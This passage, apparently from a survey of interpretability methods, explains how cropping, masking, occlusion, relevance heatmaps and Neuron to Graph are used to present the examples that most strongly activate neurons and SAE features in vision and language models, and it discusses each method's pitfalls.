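Describe-and-Dissect adds its crops to the original photographs, runs them all through the network and ranks them together by the neuron's average activation. A crop that no longer activates the neuron ranks low. Cropping also makes the average less likely to understate the neuron's response to a small object, because the object takes up more of a crop than of the full photograph.

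Bai and colleagues keep the full photographs in the ranking because crops alone can give vague or wrong descriptions. For one neuron in an early layer, the crops suggested only "blue", while the full photographs suggested something aquatic. The researchers consider the aquatic description an improvement, but it may be a mistake. By the recursion, a unit at that depth in the networks they studied has a receptive field at most 43 pixels wide, which is enough to detect blue but hardly enough to detect the sea. The full photographs may suggest water only because the bluest pictures in the dataset often show it.

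Their other example is more convincing. A neuron in a later layer responded to such small areas that the captions for the crops were misleading, and the full photographs made it clearer that the areas belonged to dogs. In the cases they show, the system also did worse without crops, because its captions mentioned irrelevant objects. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often cropping helps.

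### Using crops as inputs

Some methods cut photographs into pieces before finding which parts matter, then sort the pieces by the network's response to each one. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called ACE. It looks for concepts that matter to a whole class, such as "police van", and represents each concept as a pattern across a layer rather than as a single unit. ACE depends on the network responding to a piece of an image much as it would to the same thing in a full photograph.

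ACE starts with 50 photographs of a class and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gives about 7,250 segments per class. The segments follow the edges of areas with similar colours. Coarse segments may contain whole objects, and fine ones may contain textures. ACE enlarges each segment to the size the classifier expects, fills the space around it with grey and records the activations in a late layer. It then groups segments with similar activations and discards segments that don't fit any group, along with groups that come from only one or a few photographs.

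In one test, about 30 participants picked which of six images didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's segments and 97% of the time with examples from a hand-labelled dataset. This shows that the segments in a group look alike, but not that cropping preserved what the network was responding to in the original photographs.

Filling the area around a segment with grey creates an artificial outline, and the network may respond to that outline. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses plain rectangular crops, enlarged to fill the whole input. Many modern classifiers are trained on crops like these, so the inputs are closer to their training data. CRAFT then looks for a small number of activation patterns that can be added together in different amounts to approximate the activations of all the crops. The crops whose activations contain the most of a pattern become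 its examples.

Fel and colleagues tested the explanations by asking people to predict a classifier's answers on new images. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions, with no explanation, with ACE's examples and with CRAFT's crops.

| Task | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT, crops only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62 | 71 | 85 |
| Types of leaf | 75 | 79 | 85 |
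| Red foxes and kit foxes | 60 | 47 | 53 |

CRAFT's crops were more helpful than ACE's segments in all three tasks, although in the fox task people did worse with either method than with no explanation. The methods also differ in how they group the pieces and decide which concepts matter, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage comes from replacing the grey filling.

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, find the patterns from whole photographs, so the patterns don't depend on how the network responds to small pieces. They use crops only for illustration. They cut each ImageNet training image into a 3×3 grid, which gives 11.5 million crops of 74×74 pixels, and show the crops whose activations are most similar to each pattern.

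Researchers tested whether the crops contain the right evidence by stacking one crop for each of a class's four main patterns into a single image. They used only crops that the classifier did not assign to that class. A ResNet-50 still assigned the combined image to the intended class for 911 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For "basketball", the classifier labelled the separate crops as a jack-o'-lantern, two volleyballs and a horizontal bar, but it gave the combined image a 96% probability of being basketball.

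Ghorbani and colleagues had tried something similar with ACE's segments, scattering examples of four concepts over a blank image. An Inception-V3 classifier chose the intended class more than 80% of the time for 20 of the 100 classes tested, and more than 40% of the time for over half of them. Both results suggest that crops can keep much of the evidence for a class even when they are not in their usual arrangement. They are less informative about single units, because four crops could together produce the right class even if one had lost the property it was meant to illustrate.

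### Patches and averages

In a vision transformer, the patch with the highest activation can serve as the crop, without calculating a receptive field or choosing a threshold. But patch boundaries are arbitrary and may cut an object in half. Attention also moves information between patches, so a unit's activation at one patch can depend on something on the other side of the image. The crop shows where the activation occurred but may leave out some of what caused it.

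Sharma measured how much a patch's surroundings matter in his convolutional aircraft classifier. He blurred the patch where an SAE feature was most active and recorded how far the activation fell, then did the same with the 3×3 block of patches around it. As a control, he blurred random patches and blocks from the same images.

| Area blurred | Average fall in activation |
|---|---|
| Top patch | 0.310 |
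| Random patch | 0.033 |
| Block around the top patch | 1.578 |
| Block around a random patch | 0.286 |

The top patch mattered far more than a random one, so the grid does locate the feature. But blurring the whole block had about five times the effect of blurring the top patch alone. The random blocks show that blurring a larger area explains only a small part of this increase. For these eight features, which Sharma selected by hand, a single patch leaves out much of what the activation depends on.

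An earlier alternative combines the crops into one picture. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, took up to 100 of each neuron's top images, cropped them to the receptive field and averaged them pixel by pixel:

$$\text{NF} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{a_j}{a_{\max}}\, I_j$$

$I_j$ is the $j$th crop, $a_j$ is its activation and $a_{\max}$ is the neuron's highest activation. Crops with higher activations count for more in the average, which included only images with at least 70% of the highest activation. The crops ranged from 7 pixels wide in the network's first layer to 139 in the fifth. Some averages showed recognisable dog faces, flowers or cars, while others were blurry.

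A sharp average is good evidence that the crops share a shape in the same place, and the red-spot channel would probably give a clear red blob. A blur is harder to interpret, because the neuron may still have a simple concept that would be obvious from nine separate crops. For example, if a neuron detects stripes but their positions vary, the light and dark bands cancel out and leave a flat grey. Averaging is more useful as a quick summary than as a replacement for the examples.

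### Checking what a crop has lost

A tight crop can hide a concept just as a full photograph can. A crop for neuron 1028 needs to include some sky, because a reader who saw only leaves could not tell that the vegetation had to be on the horizon.

One way to check a crop is to run it through the network again and measure how much of the activation remains:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{a(\text{crop})}{a(\text{full image})}$$

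If a unit's activation is 12 on the full photograph and 11 on the crop, the crop has retained 92% of the activation and probably contains most of what matters. If the activation on the crop is 3, something outside the crop was contributing, and the researcher can enlarge the crop until most of the activation returns. The activation can also be higher on the crop than on the full photograph, which suggests that the surroundings were suppressing the unit. A crop of the same size from elsewhere in the photograph is a useful control, because a unit that responds to almost anything would retain most of its activation on any crop.

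In Describe-and-Dissect, Bai and colleagues run the crops through the network again, but they use the results only for ranking and don't report how much activation the crops retained. That figure would help readers judge whether a crop is a fair example.

The result also depends on how the researcher presents the crop to the network. She can put it back in its original place on a blank canvas, which preserves its size and position. In an ordinary convolutional network, a crop of the full receptive field then gives exactly the original activation at the peak, because pixels outside the field can't affect that activation. Only smaller crops are informative, and with those the edge between the crop and the canvas may itself affect the unit.

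Enlarging the crop to fill the input avoids this edge but changes the scale. A 10×10 crop enlarged to 224×224 is magnified about 22 times. If a channel with a 10-pixel field detects small red spots, a magnified ladybird may fill that field with red, and the activation could disappear even though the crop was perfect. Later layers may tolerate changes in scale better. ACE, for instance, grouped car windows together even when one was twice the size of another. But ACE also stretches segments without preserving their proportions, and Ghorbani and colleagues warn that it works best with classifiers robust to changes in scale and shape.

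Because of these problems, each crop is best shown beside the photograph it came from, with a box marking its position. Readers can then see both where to look and what the crop left out. Ghorbani and colleagues display each segment above its source image, and Sharma saved the source images along with the top patches. Fel and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. When they added heatmaps showing where each concept appeared in the full image, correct predictions rose from 85% to 94% for huskies and wolves, and from 85% to 86% for leaves. The heatmaps did not help with the foxes.

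## Masking an example down to the evidence

A crop usually contains more than the evidence, because the evidence is rarely rectangular. Even a tight crop of a ladybird has leaf in all four corners. In deep layers, cropping to the receptive field removes very little of the image. A mask removes more by covering every part of the image that seems to have contributed little to the unit's activation.

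To make a mask, a program needs to estimate how much each part of the image contributes to the unit's activation. It can do this by enlarging the unit's activation map to the size of the image, tracing the activation back to the pixels, or covering small areas and measuring how far the activation falls.

### Enlarging the activation map

The activation map takes almost no extra computation, because the network produces it anyway. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used it to compare units with concepts that people had labelled in a large set of images, mostly pixel by pixel. Each map was enlarged with bilinear interpolation, which gives a pixel between map positions a weighted average of the activations around it. If two neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart and have activations of 8 and 2, the pixel halfway between them gets 5.

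Enlarging the map makes it look smooth but adds no detail. With a threshold of 4, the edge of the mask in this example falls about 11 pixels from the stronger position, regardless of what the photograph shows there.

Bau and colleagues set a threshold $T_k$ for each unit so that only 0.5% of its activations, across all positions in all images, exceed it:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

On a 13 by 13 map, that averages less than one position per image. Many photographs therefore have nothing highlighted, unlike with Otsu's method, while a unit's top images may have large highlighted areas.

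To match a unit with a concept, they measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped the labelled ones, using intersection over union (IoU), the ratio of shared to total area. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. Two regions of 100 pixels each have an IoU of 0.04 when they share only about 8 pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is very low, and that even the best examples in the paper reach only about 0.3.

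This is a good reason to doubt some of the labels, but a low IoU doesn't mean the map is in the wrong place. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels in a dataset and the mask covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if every highlighted pixel lies on the concept. A unit whose map accurately highlights wheels would also get a low score for "car".

Achtibat and colleagues also point out that enlarging the activation map blurs the location of the evidence and works only for layers whose activations have positions. A unit in a fully connected layer combines everything in the layer below, so it has no map to enlarge.

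### Tracing the activation back to the pixels

Relevance propagation works for both kinds of layer. It usually starts from a class score, but it can also start from a hidden unit's activation and divide that activation among the pixels. The heatmap then shows which pixels contributed to the unit's activation, regardless of how the activation affected later layers.

Achtibat and colleagues start from the channel's activations at all positions. Dreyer and colleagues, in PURE, start only from the position with the highest activation. If a photograph contains two ladybirds, the heatmap from all positions marks both, while the heatmap from the peak marks only the one that activated the red-spot channel more. Starting from the peak makes sense when the example is cropped around it.

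A class-specific heatmap for the same channel leaves out places where the channel was active but made no difference to the class. It suits examples chosen by relevance, while an activation heatmap suits those chosen by activation.

Each unit's heatmap needs its own backward pass, so a layer with 512 channels and nine examples per channel needs 4,608 passes, which is manageable. The more serious drawback is that the heatmap depends on the rule for dividing relevance, and a misleading heatmap can look as sharp as an accurate one.

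### Covering regions and measuring the drop

Occlusion avoids having to choose a rule by changing the image and observing the result. Zeiler and Fergus did this by sliding a grey square over the image. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues turned occlusion into a procedure for individual units. They studied two networks with the same structure, one trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and the other to recognise ImageNet's objects.

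One method places an 11 by 11 patch of random pixels on each of a unit's top images, runs the image through the network and records how much the unit's activation changes. It repeats this across the image, moving the patch 3 pixels at a time, which takes about 5,000 copies of each image. The result is a discrepancy map, with the highest values where covering the image changed the activation most.

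They also centred these maps on the unit's peak and averaged them over its top images to measure how large an area the unit depends on. In the last pooling layer, the full receptive field was 195 pixels wide, but the area that mattered averaged 72 pixels wide in the scene network and 70 in the object network, or about 14% and 13% of the field's area. In the first pooling layer, the full field was 19 pixels wide and the area that mattered was 18. Luo and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion from gradients. A mask therefore removes much more of a deep layer's crops than of an early layer's.

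Occlusion takes a lot of compute. A single forward pass gives the drop for every unit at once, so the number of passes depends on the number of different images. If the 512 channels in the earlier example all had different top images, occlusion would take about 23 million passes.

Covering one patch at a time can also miss evidence that occurs twice. Suppose two ladybirds each produce an activation of 5, and the researcher records the highest value in the activation map. Covering either ladybird leaves the other, so the recorded value stays at 5 and the discrepancy map is blank at both. Large objects cause a similar problem, because a small patch may hide too little of a bus to change the recorded value. A larger patch would hide more of the bus but locate the evidence less precisely.

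Zhou and colleagues had another method that handles repeated evidence better, because it removes regions one after another without putting them back. It divides the photograph into segments, tries removing each one, and permanently removes the one whose removal lowers the correct class's score least. It repeats this until the network misclassifies the photograph. The last correctly classified version contains roughly the minimum the network needs. With 50 segments, this takes at most 1,275 forward passes.

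They repeated the procedure on images in which people had outlined the objects, to count which objects remained. The bed remained in 87% of the minimal bedroom images, but the wall in only 28% and the window in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of the bookstore images, and the paintings in 81% of the art gallery images.

These results concern whole classes, but a researcher could apply the same procedure to a unit and stop when its activation falls below, say, half of the original. With the two ladybirds, the program would remove one and keep the other. The result would be a clear example of a red spot but would hide that the photograph contained two. A minimal image shows enough evidence to produce the response, but other parts of the photograph might have been enough as well.

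### Turning a heatmap into a mask

Achtibat and colleagues and Dreyer and colleagues turn heatmaps into masks in the same way. The program smooths the heatmap, divides it by its highest value so that the peak is 1, and covers every pixel below a threshold $T$:

$$S = G_K * H \qquad\qquad N_p = \frac{S_p}{\max_q S_q} \qquad\qquad \text{keep pixel } p \text{ if } N_p \ge T$$

$H$ is the heatmap and $G_K$ is a Gaussian filter $K$ pixels wide. The filter replaces each value with an average of the values around it, giving nearer pixels more weight.

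Smoothing is useful because heatmaps are often speckled. Without smoothing, any threshold on a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 8, 0, 8, 0 and 0 leaves two isolated pixels. A small filter with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turns the row into 0, 2, 4, 4, 4, 2 and 0. After scaling, a threshold of 0.4 keeps the middle five pixels as one connected piece.

The threshold determines how much of the image remains after masking. Another row might have the values 0.02, 0.05, 0.30, 1.0, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.03 after smoothing and scaling.

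| Threshold | Values kept | Number of pixels | Share of total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All | 7 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.30, 1.0, 0.60, 0.20 | 4 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 1.0, 0.60 | 2 | 73% |

Achtibat and colleagues set the threshold at 40% of the peak in their main illustration, so the mask shows only the core of the evidence and may cut off weaker parts. Dreyer and colleagues use 1%, which removes only what contributed almost nothing.

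The width of the filter also affects how much of the image a mask hides. Dreyer and colleagues use a 5-pixel filter for the crops they score with CLIP and DINOv2, and a 51-pixel filter for the figures in their paper. On an image 224 pixels wide, the 51-pixel filter spans almost a quarter of the width. It spreads the relevance over a large, rounded area, which gives a person more to recognise. The 5-pixel filter keeps the crop close to the evidence. A 1% threshold therefore hides different amounts at the two widths, so readers need to know both the threshold and the filter width.

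A threshold tied to the peak is also sensitive to a single extreme value. If the brightest pixel in the row had been four times as bright, the value of 0.60 would have become 0.15 after scaling, and the 40% mask would have kept only one pixel. Another option is to keep the smallest set of locations that accounts for a fixed share of the total. *From Activation to Intervention* uses this rule to choose which patches of an image to edit, keeping enough patches to make up 80% of the total patch activation, and never fewer than four. Without that minimum, the rule would keep three of the seven values in the table.

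The final step is to cover the rest of the example. Solid black removes every distraction, but Dreyer and colleagues use black with 40% transparency, so a reader can still make out the surroundings.

### From whole photographs to masked crops

Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure in a figure with four rows. The top row shows the full photographs that most strongly activated one channel, and it is hard to see what they have in common. The second row shows them cropped to the receptive field at the channel's peak, which removes much of the scenery but still leaves several things in each crop. The third row shows the heatmaps for these crops, with the relevant pixels in bright colours.

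In the bottom row, a mask covers everything below 40% of the heatmap's peak. The remaining pieces are clearly all orange or red. In a photograph of a field of flowers, the crop and heatmap show that the channel was responding to some red and orange pots near the bottom left corner, even though the photograph as a whole seems to have little to do with red.

A second figure, for a different channel, shows how a full photograph can suggest the wrong concept. One photograph is of a bird with a striking red spot on its head, and another is of a drilling machine with a bright blue spark. The heatmaps instead highlight the stripes on the bird's breast and thin, hair-like sparks on the right of the machine. Achtibat and colleagues say the red spot and the blue spark distracted them too.

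Dreyer and colleagues compare full, cropped and masked examples for three neurons. Cropping removes distracting objects, and masking then darkens what remains around the evidence. The neurons are numbered consecutively (1028, 1029 and 1030), so the researchers probably did not choose them as the clearest cases. This makes the comparison a little more convincing than a hand-picked figure, though it is still a visual impression of three neurons.

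In both papers, cropping enlarges the evidence so that a reader can see it, and masking shows which part of the crop to look at. Masking the full photograph instead might leave a few bright pixels in a black rectangle.

### What a mask can damage

Dreyer and colleagues mask the images in their figures but not the images they give to CLIP, because a mask may produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. A person understands that a black area means "ignore this", but a network processes it as part of the picture.

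In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and ran the results through a ResNet-50. As they covered more patches, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. The model classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they covered. With a quarter of the image covered, most predictions were unrelated to what was still visible.

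The classifier was responding to the grid of edges that the black squares created, and ACE's grey filling could cause the same problem. A researcher who checks a mask by running the masked photograph through the network could therefore get a misleading activation.

This is also a problem when occlusion is used to find evidence. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that scores regions by covering many combinations of them, with eight different covering colours. For the ResNet, the explanations from different colours agreed hardly more than random explanations did. They then tested the explanations by covering the highest-scoring regions. The classifier's answers changed about as quickly with random explanations as with LIME's, so this test could not be used to distinguish good explanations from meaningless ones.

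Zhou and colleagues' small patches probably do much less harm, because each covers only about 0.2% of the image, whereas a mask at 40% of the peak may cover most of it.

Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they can process an image with the hidden patches left out instead of painted black. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a transformer given only the visible patches usually kept its original prediction or made one that fit the visible part.

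The benefit comes from leaving the patches out, and transformers can still go wrong when the patches are blacked out instead. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. They reduce this bias by training a linear correction on the model's outputs, which takes much less computation than retraining the model. The correction changes only the final answer, so it would not restore the activation of a unit inside the network.

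The greater danger for a human reader is false confidence. A heatmap suggests degrees of importance, but a mask reduces them to a sharp boundary between what counts and what doesn't. If the heatmap is wrong, the mask hides the pixels that would have let the reader notice. Showing the unmasked crop beside the masked one is an easy way to reduce this risk.

### Masks for SAE features

For an SAE feature in a vision transformer, a program can mask an image by covering the patches where the feature is inactive. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a model that answers questions about images, using an SAE with about 131,000 features.

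In one study, researchers selected the five images with the highest average activation for each feature from a set of 46,684. They left the most active of each image's 576 patches visible and blacked out the rest. A larger model, with 72 billion parameters, then described what the five masked images had in common, or replied that it could find nothing. Two experts checked 60 of the descriptions and judged 75% correct.

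Zhang and colleagues also used a separate model to outline whatever the description named, and compared this outline with the active patches. The average IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. It was highest for materials, at 0.39, and lowest for colours, at 0.10. The descriptions are clearly related to the active patches, but the outlines and patches often differ greatly. A low IoU can mean that the description or the outline is wrong, or that the feature responds to only part of the object.

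In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) argue that these black masks remove too much context. They kept the masks but also gave the describing model the question and answer that came with each image. Averaged over five levels of strictness, CLIP then matched 66% of the descriptions to their source images, compared with 25% for the earlier method.

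The improvement is large but may have little to do with seeing the images better. The new method may have skipped the harder features, since it produced 470 visual concepts and 132 that combined images and text, while the earlier one produced 1,391 visual concepts. The added text can also reveal the subject. A question about the colour of a bus would suggest "bus" even if the only visible patches showed a road sign.

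Lanza and colleagues also found that black masks made scores from CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, less reliable, so they blurred the inactive patches instead when calculating scores. Their finding supports Dreyer and colleagues' decision not to give masked images to CLIP.

Other methods keep the context by showing more than the masked version. *One-Step is Enough* (2024), which describes SAE features in a model that generates images, gives GPT-4o both the whole images and copies with the inactive areas covered in white. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) highlights the areas that contributed most and leaves the rest of each image visible. Either approach shows the describing model that a patch of brown fur belongs to a dog.

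### Checking a mask against the objects in the image

Active patches are often scattered, so a mask may leave pieces of several objects visible. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, try to avoid such examples when choosing reference samples. They first divide each image into clusters of patches that are close together and attend strongly to one another, which often correspond to objects. They then score each image by

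$$\Psi = \bar{z} \times \max_g \frac{|M \cap C_g|}{|M \cup C_g|}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the feature's average activation, $M$ is the set of patches on which it is active and $C_g$ is one of the clusters. An image scores highly if the feature is strongly active and its active patches closely match a single cluster.

They illustrate this with a feature that they interpret as "rice". In one image, the active patches match the rice well. In another, they include part of the table, and in a third they lie on the background of a shelf whose colour resembles rice. The average activation rises from the first image to the third, while the match with a cluster gets worse. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

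| Image | Average activation | Best IoU with a cluster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Rice and table | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Shelf | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The combined score ranks the rice first, while activation alone would rank the shelf first. Liao and colleagues then widen each mask by one patch in every direction, which gives the describing model some of the surroundings. This seems sensible given Sharma's blurring test.

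The filtering is harder to justify. Liao and colleagues treat the shelf as a false alarm caused by its colour, but the shelf activates the feature more than the rice does. Perhaps the feature responds to a pale, grainy surface, and "rice" is the wrong name. In that case the shelf is the most informative of the three images, and the filter removes it because it doesn't look like a tidy object. A feature for small red spots scattered across a scene would also score badly, even if it were consistent. The filter produces examples that are easy to name, which is useful for display, but a researcher testing the name should look at the rejected images too.

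Even an accurate mask may not identify the concept. *From Activation to Intervention* gives the example of two SAE features that are active on nearly the same areas, one related to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. Their masks would look almost identical.

### When the active patch is not the source

Patch masks rely on the assumption that the evidence for an activation lies in the patch where the activation appears. This assumption becomes less reliable in later layers because attention mixes information between patches.

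Suppose a photograph shows pills spilled on a floor. The patch showing the pills starts with 10 units of information about pills, and a patch of bare floor starts with none. In one attention step, the floor patch gets 90% of its new content from the pill patch and 10% from itself, while the pill patch gets 80% from the floor patch and 20% from itself. The floor patch now has 9 units of pill information and the pill patch has 2. An SAE feature for pills would be most active on the floor, so a mask that kept only its most active patches would show the floor and hide the pills.

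Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a real case like this, in a CLIP vision transformer, in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. A feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor. When they used AttnLRP to trace the activation back to the input, the most relevant patches were those showing spilled pills. The feature was active only when the image contained both pills and a frowning face, which could not be inferred from the floor patch alone.

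One test of the method started with a blank image and added patches from the original, most important first. If the ranking is right, the feature's activation should return quickly. Ranking patches by AttnLRP restored it much faster than ranking them by the feature's own activation, and slightly faster even for features whose active patches matched their evidence. This test is important because adding patches shows what changes the activation, which an attribution score alone does not. Its weakness is that a mostly blank image is an unusual input.

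To see how common the problem is, Han and colleagues examined the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, where they affected about 14% of the features. These features often represented abstract concepts, such as "three" or "knight in armour". In the early layers, all the mismatched features were active only on the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. This token doesn't correspond to any patch, so a mask of active patches is empty for these features.

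The counts depend on what the researchers judged to be a mismatch, but they suggest that patch masks are adequate for most features, even in late layers. The AttnLRP check requires a backward pass for each feature and image, which would be slow for an SAE with 131,000 features. A researcher could reserve it for features whose active patches are scattered or repeatedly fall on empty background.

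## Cutting text examples down to the words that matter

A text feature can be most active on a token that didn't cause the activation, just as the feature for spilled pills was most active on a patch of bare floor. For example, a word may make the feature activate on a full stop ten tokens later, so a reader who looks only at the full stop will learn almost nothing about the feature.

### Where a feature is active and why

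Researchers usually show a short window of text, with darker shading on tokens that have higher activations. For a language model, they replace the shading with numbers or symbols. OpenAI's study of GPT-2 neurons listed every token with its activation, while EleutherAI, a research group, puts double angle brackets around the most active tokens. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) still gives its describing model ten passages with an activation for each token. It notes that the top passages were often so similar that they biased the model towards their literal wording.

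Shading accurately shows where a feature is active, but not why it is active there. By the middle of the network, attention has copied so much information between tokens that the activations at a full stop can encode much of the sentence before it.

In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) traced some SAE activations in a Llama model back to the input tokens. One feature, labelled as climate change and its impacts, had an activation of 7.5 on the word "environmental". The method attributed 9.4 to "climate", 21 tokens earlier, and −0.7 to "environmental" itself. A feature for simplicity had an activation of 3.5 on a comma, and the largest contribution, 1.7, came from the earlier word "simple".

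For many other features, the active token is enough. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what an MLP block computes. They used the weights to list tokens that should activate each feature, then ran each token through the model by itself. At least one listed token activated the feature for 59% of features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. These are rough estimates, because the list may miss tokens that would work, and a feature that responds to a single token may also respond to something else. One feature activated on "receptor" alone but was also active on code for drawing plots.

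### Choosing the window

A text window is like an image crop. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token windows to miss features that depend on longer contexts, but longer windows would have required fewer examples or a stronger, more expensive model to write the descriptions.

A short window can hide the cause of an activation without any sign that something is missing. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations in passages of 256 tokens, so an activation in a 32-token window could depend on up to 224 earlier tokens that the reader never saw. The length of the recorded passage also affects how many features activate at all. The share of features in their largest SAE that never activated fell from 15% with 256-token passages to 5% with 1,024-token passages, the length used to train it.

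*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that depends on the words "category: reptiles" and on an earlier "idae", the ending of scientific family names such as Gekkonidae. The distance between the two varies. A window of six tokens would include "category: reptiles" but cut off the "idae".

A long window of text, like a full photograph, contains many things that a reader could mistake for the concept. Many features don't need one. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that SAEs are organised around the most common n-grams, which are short runs of adjacent tokens. But *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains features on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. Each of these features has one activation per turn, so there is no single token to shade and the reader needs the full text.

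In a model that reads from left to right, tokens after the active one can't have caused the activation, but they can still help a reader see what the feature does. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "on" and certain verbs, and that mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of". A program that identifies causes can drop the later tokens, but a display should probably keep a few of them.

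### Neuron to Graph

Neuron to Graph, a method from Foote and colleagues, finds the words necessary for a neuron's activation by changing the text and measuring the activation again. It starts with the passages that activate the neuron most, and has four steps.

The first step shortens the passage. The program keeps only the most active token, then restores the tokens before it one at a time, nearest first, until the activation is at least half of the original:

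$$\frac{a(\text{shortened text})}{a(\text{full text})} \ge 0.5$$

The second step replaces each remaining token in turn with a padding token, which has no meaning of its own but keeps the other tokens in their places. If $a$ is the activation on the shortened text and $a_{-k}$ is the activation with token $k$ masked, the importance of token $k$ is

$$I_k = 1 - \frac{a_{-k}}{a}$$

An earlier paper on the method, *N2G* (2023), treats a token as important if this exceeds 0.75.

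In the third step, the program uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to generate replacements for each important token. It keeps a replacement if the neuron's activation is still at least half of what it was on the shortened text. Finally, it merges the results into a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the words that must come before each one. A wildcard marks any position where the particular word doesn't matter.

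### One sentence, word by word

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on the full stop in "We went on Friday and the waiter forgot to bring the soup." The program begins with the full stop alone and works backwards. With "forgot to bring the soup." the activation is only 0.8. Adding "waiter" raises it to 8, which is more than half of 10, so the program stops there. It then masks each word:

| Word masked | Activation on the full stop | Importance | Activation with only this word unmasked |
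|---|---|---|---|
| waiter | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0 |
| forgot | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0 |
| to | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| bring | 7.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| the | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| soup | 6.0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Only "waiter" and "forgot" pass the threshold of 0.75. Replacing "waiter" with "waitress" might give 7.6, and with "postman" 0.4. Replacing "forgot" with "refused" might give 6.8, and with "remembered" 0. The feature now looks like one for bad restaurant service, which a shaded full stop alone would not have shown.

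The last column shows the opposite test, which starts with every word masked and restores one at a time. By this test, no word matters. Both results are correct because the feature needs "waiter" and "forgot" together. Removing either word destroys the activation, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Restoring both gives an activation of 5.2.

The opposite can happen when either of two words is enough. Suppose another feature is active on the full stop in "The service was rude and slow." and needs only one of the two complaints. Masking either word alone changes nothing because the other remains, which is the same problem occlusion had with the two ladybirds. Restoring either word to a masked sentence brings back the full activation. Neuron to Graph would shorten the text to "slow." and identify "slow" as important, but the reader would not see "rude".

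Some attribution methods can't tell these cases apart. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when the two words are present and 0 when they are masked, and ignore the other words. If the feature needs both words, its activation might be $8x_1x_2$. If either is enough, it might be $8(x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)$. Integrated gradients raises both values from 0 to 1 together and averages the gradient along the way, so the first word's share in the two cases is

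$$\int_0^1 8t\,dt = 4 \qquad\qquad \int_0^1 8(1-t)\,dt = 4$$

| Test of the first word | Both words needed | Either word enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fall when masked | 8 | 0 |
| Rise when restored alone | 0 | 8 |
| Share by integrated gradients | 4 | 4 |

It makes sense to run both the masking and the restoring tests. Together they take 62 runs for a window with 31 tokens before the active one, compared with 465 to mask every possible pair. If a word matters in only one test, the researcher can test it together with the few other words that behave the same way.

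### How well the graphs predict a neuron

Foote and colleagues built a graph for each of the 18,432 neurons in a six-layer language model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics card. They made each graph from ten of the 20 passages that activated the neuron most strongly, then used it to predict where the neuron would fire in the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing if its activation was above half its maximum.

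They compared the graphs with two simpler predictors. One stored only which tokens had been active, and the other also required the five preceding tokens to match exactly. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, recall is the share of real firings that were predicted, and F1 is high only when both are high.

| Predictor | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | F1, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer | F1, last layer |
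|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Active token only | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Exact five-token context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The second row shows roughly how well a reader could predict activations from the shaded tokens alone. Its precision in the last layer was only 0.20, and adding the necessary context nearly doubled this. The graphs still did much worse in the last layer than in the first, partly because they match exact words and later neurons often respond to more general ideas. One neuron responded to almost any repeated sequence of tokens, a pattern that no list of words can describe. The test covered only the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, so it doesn't show how well the graphs predict weaker activations.

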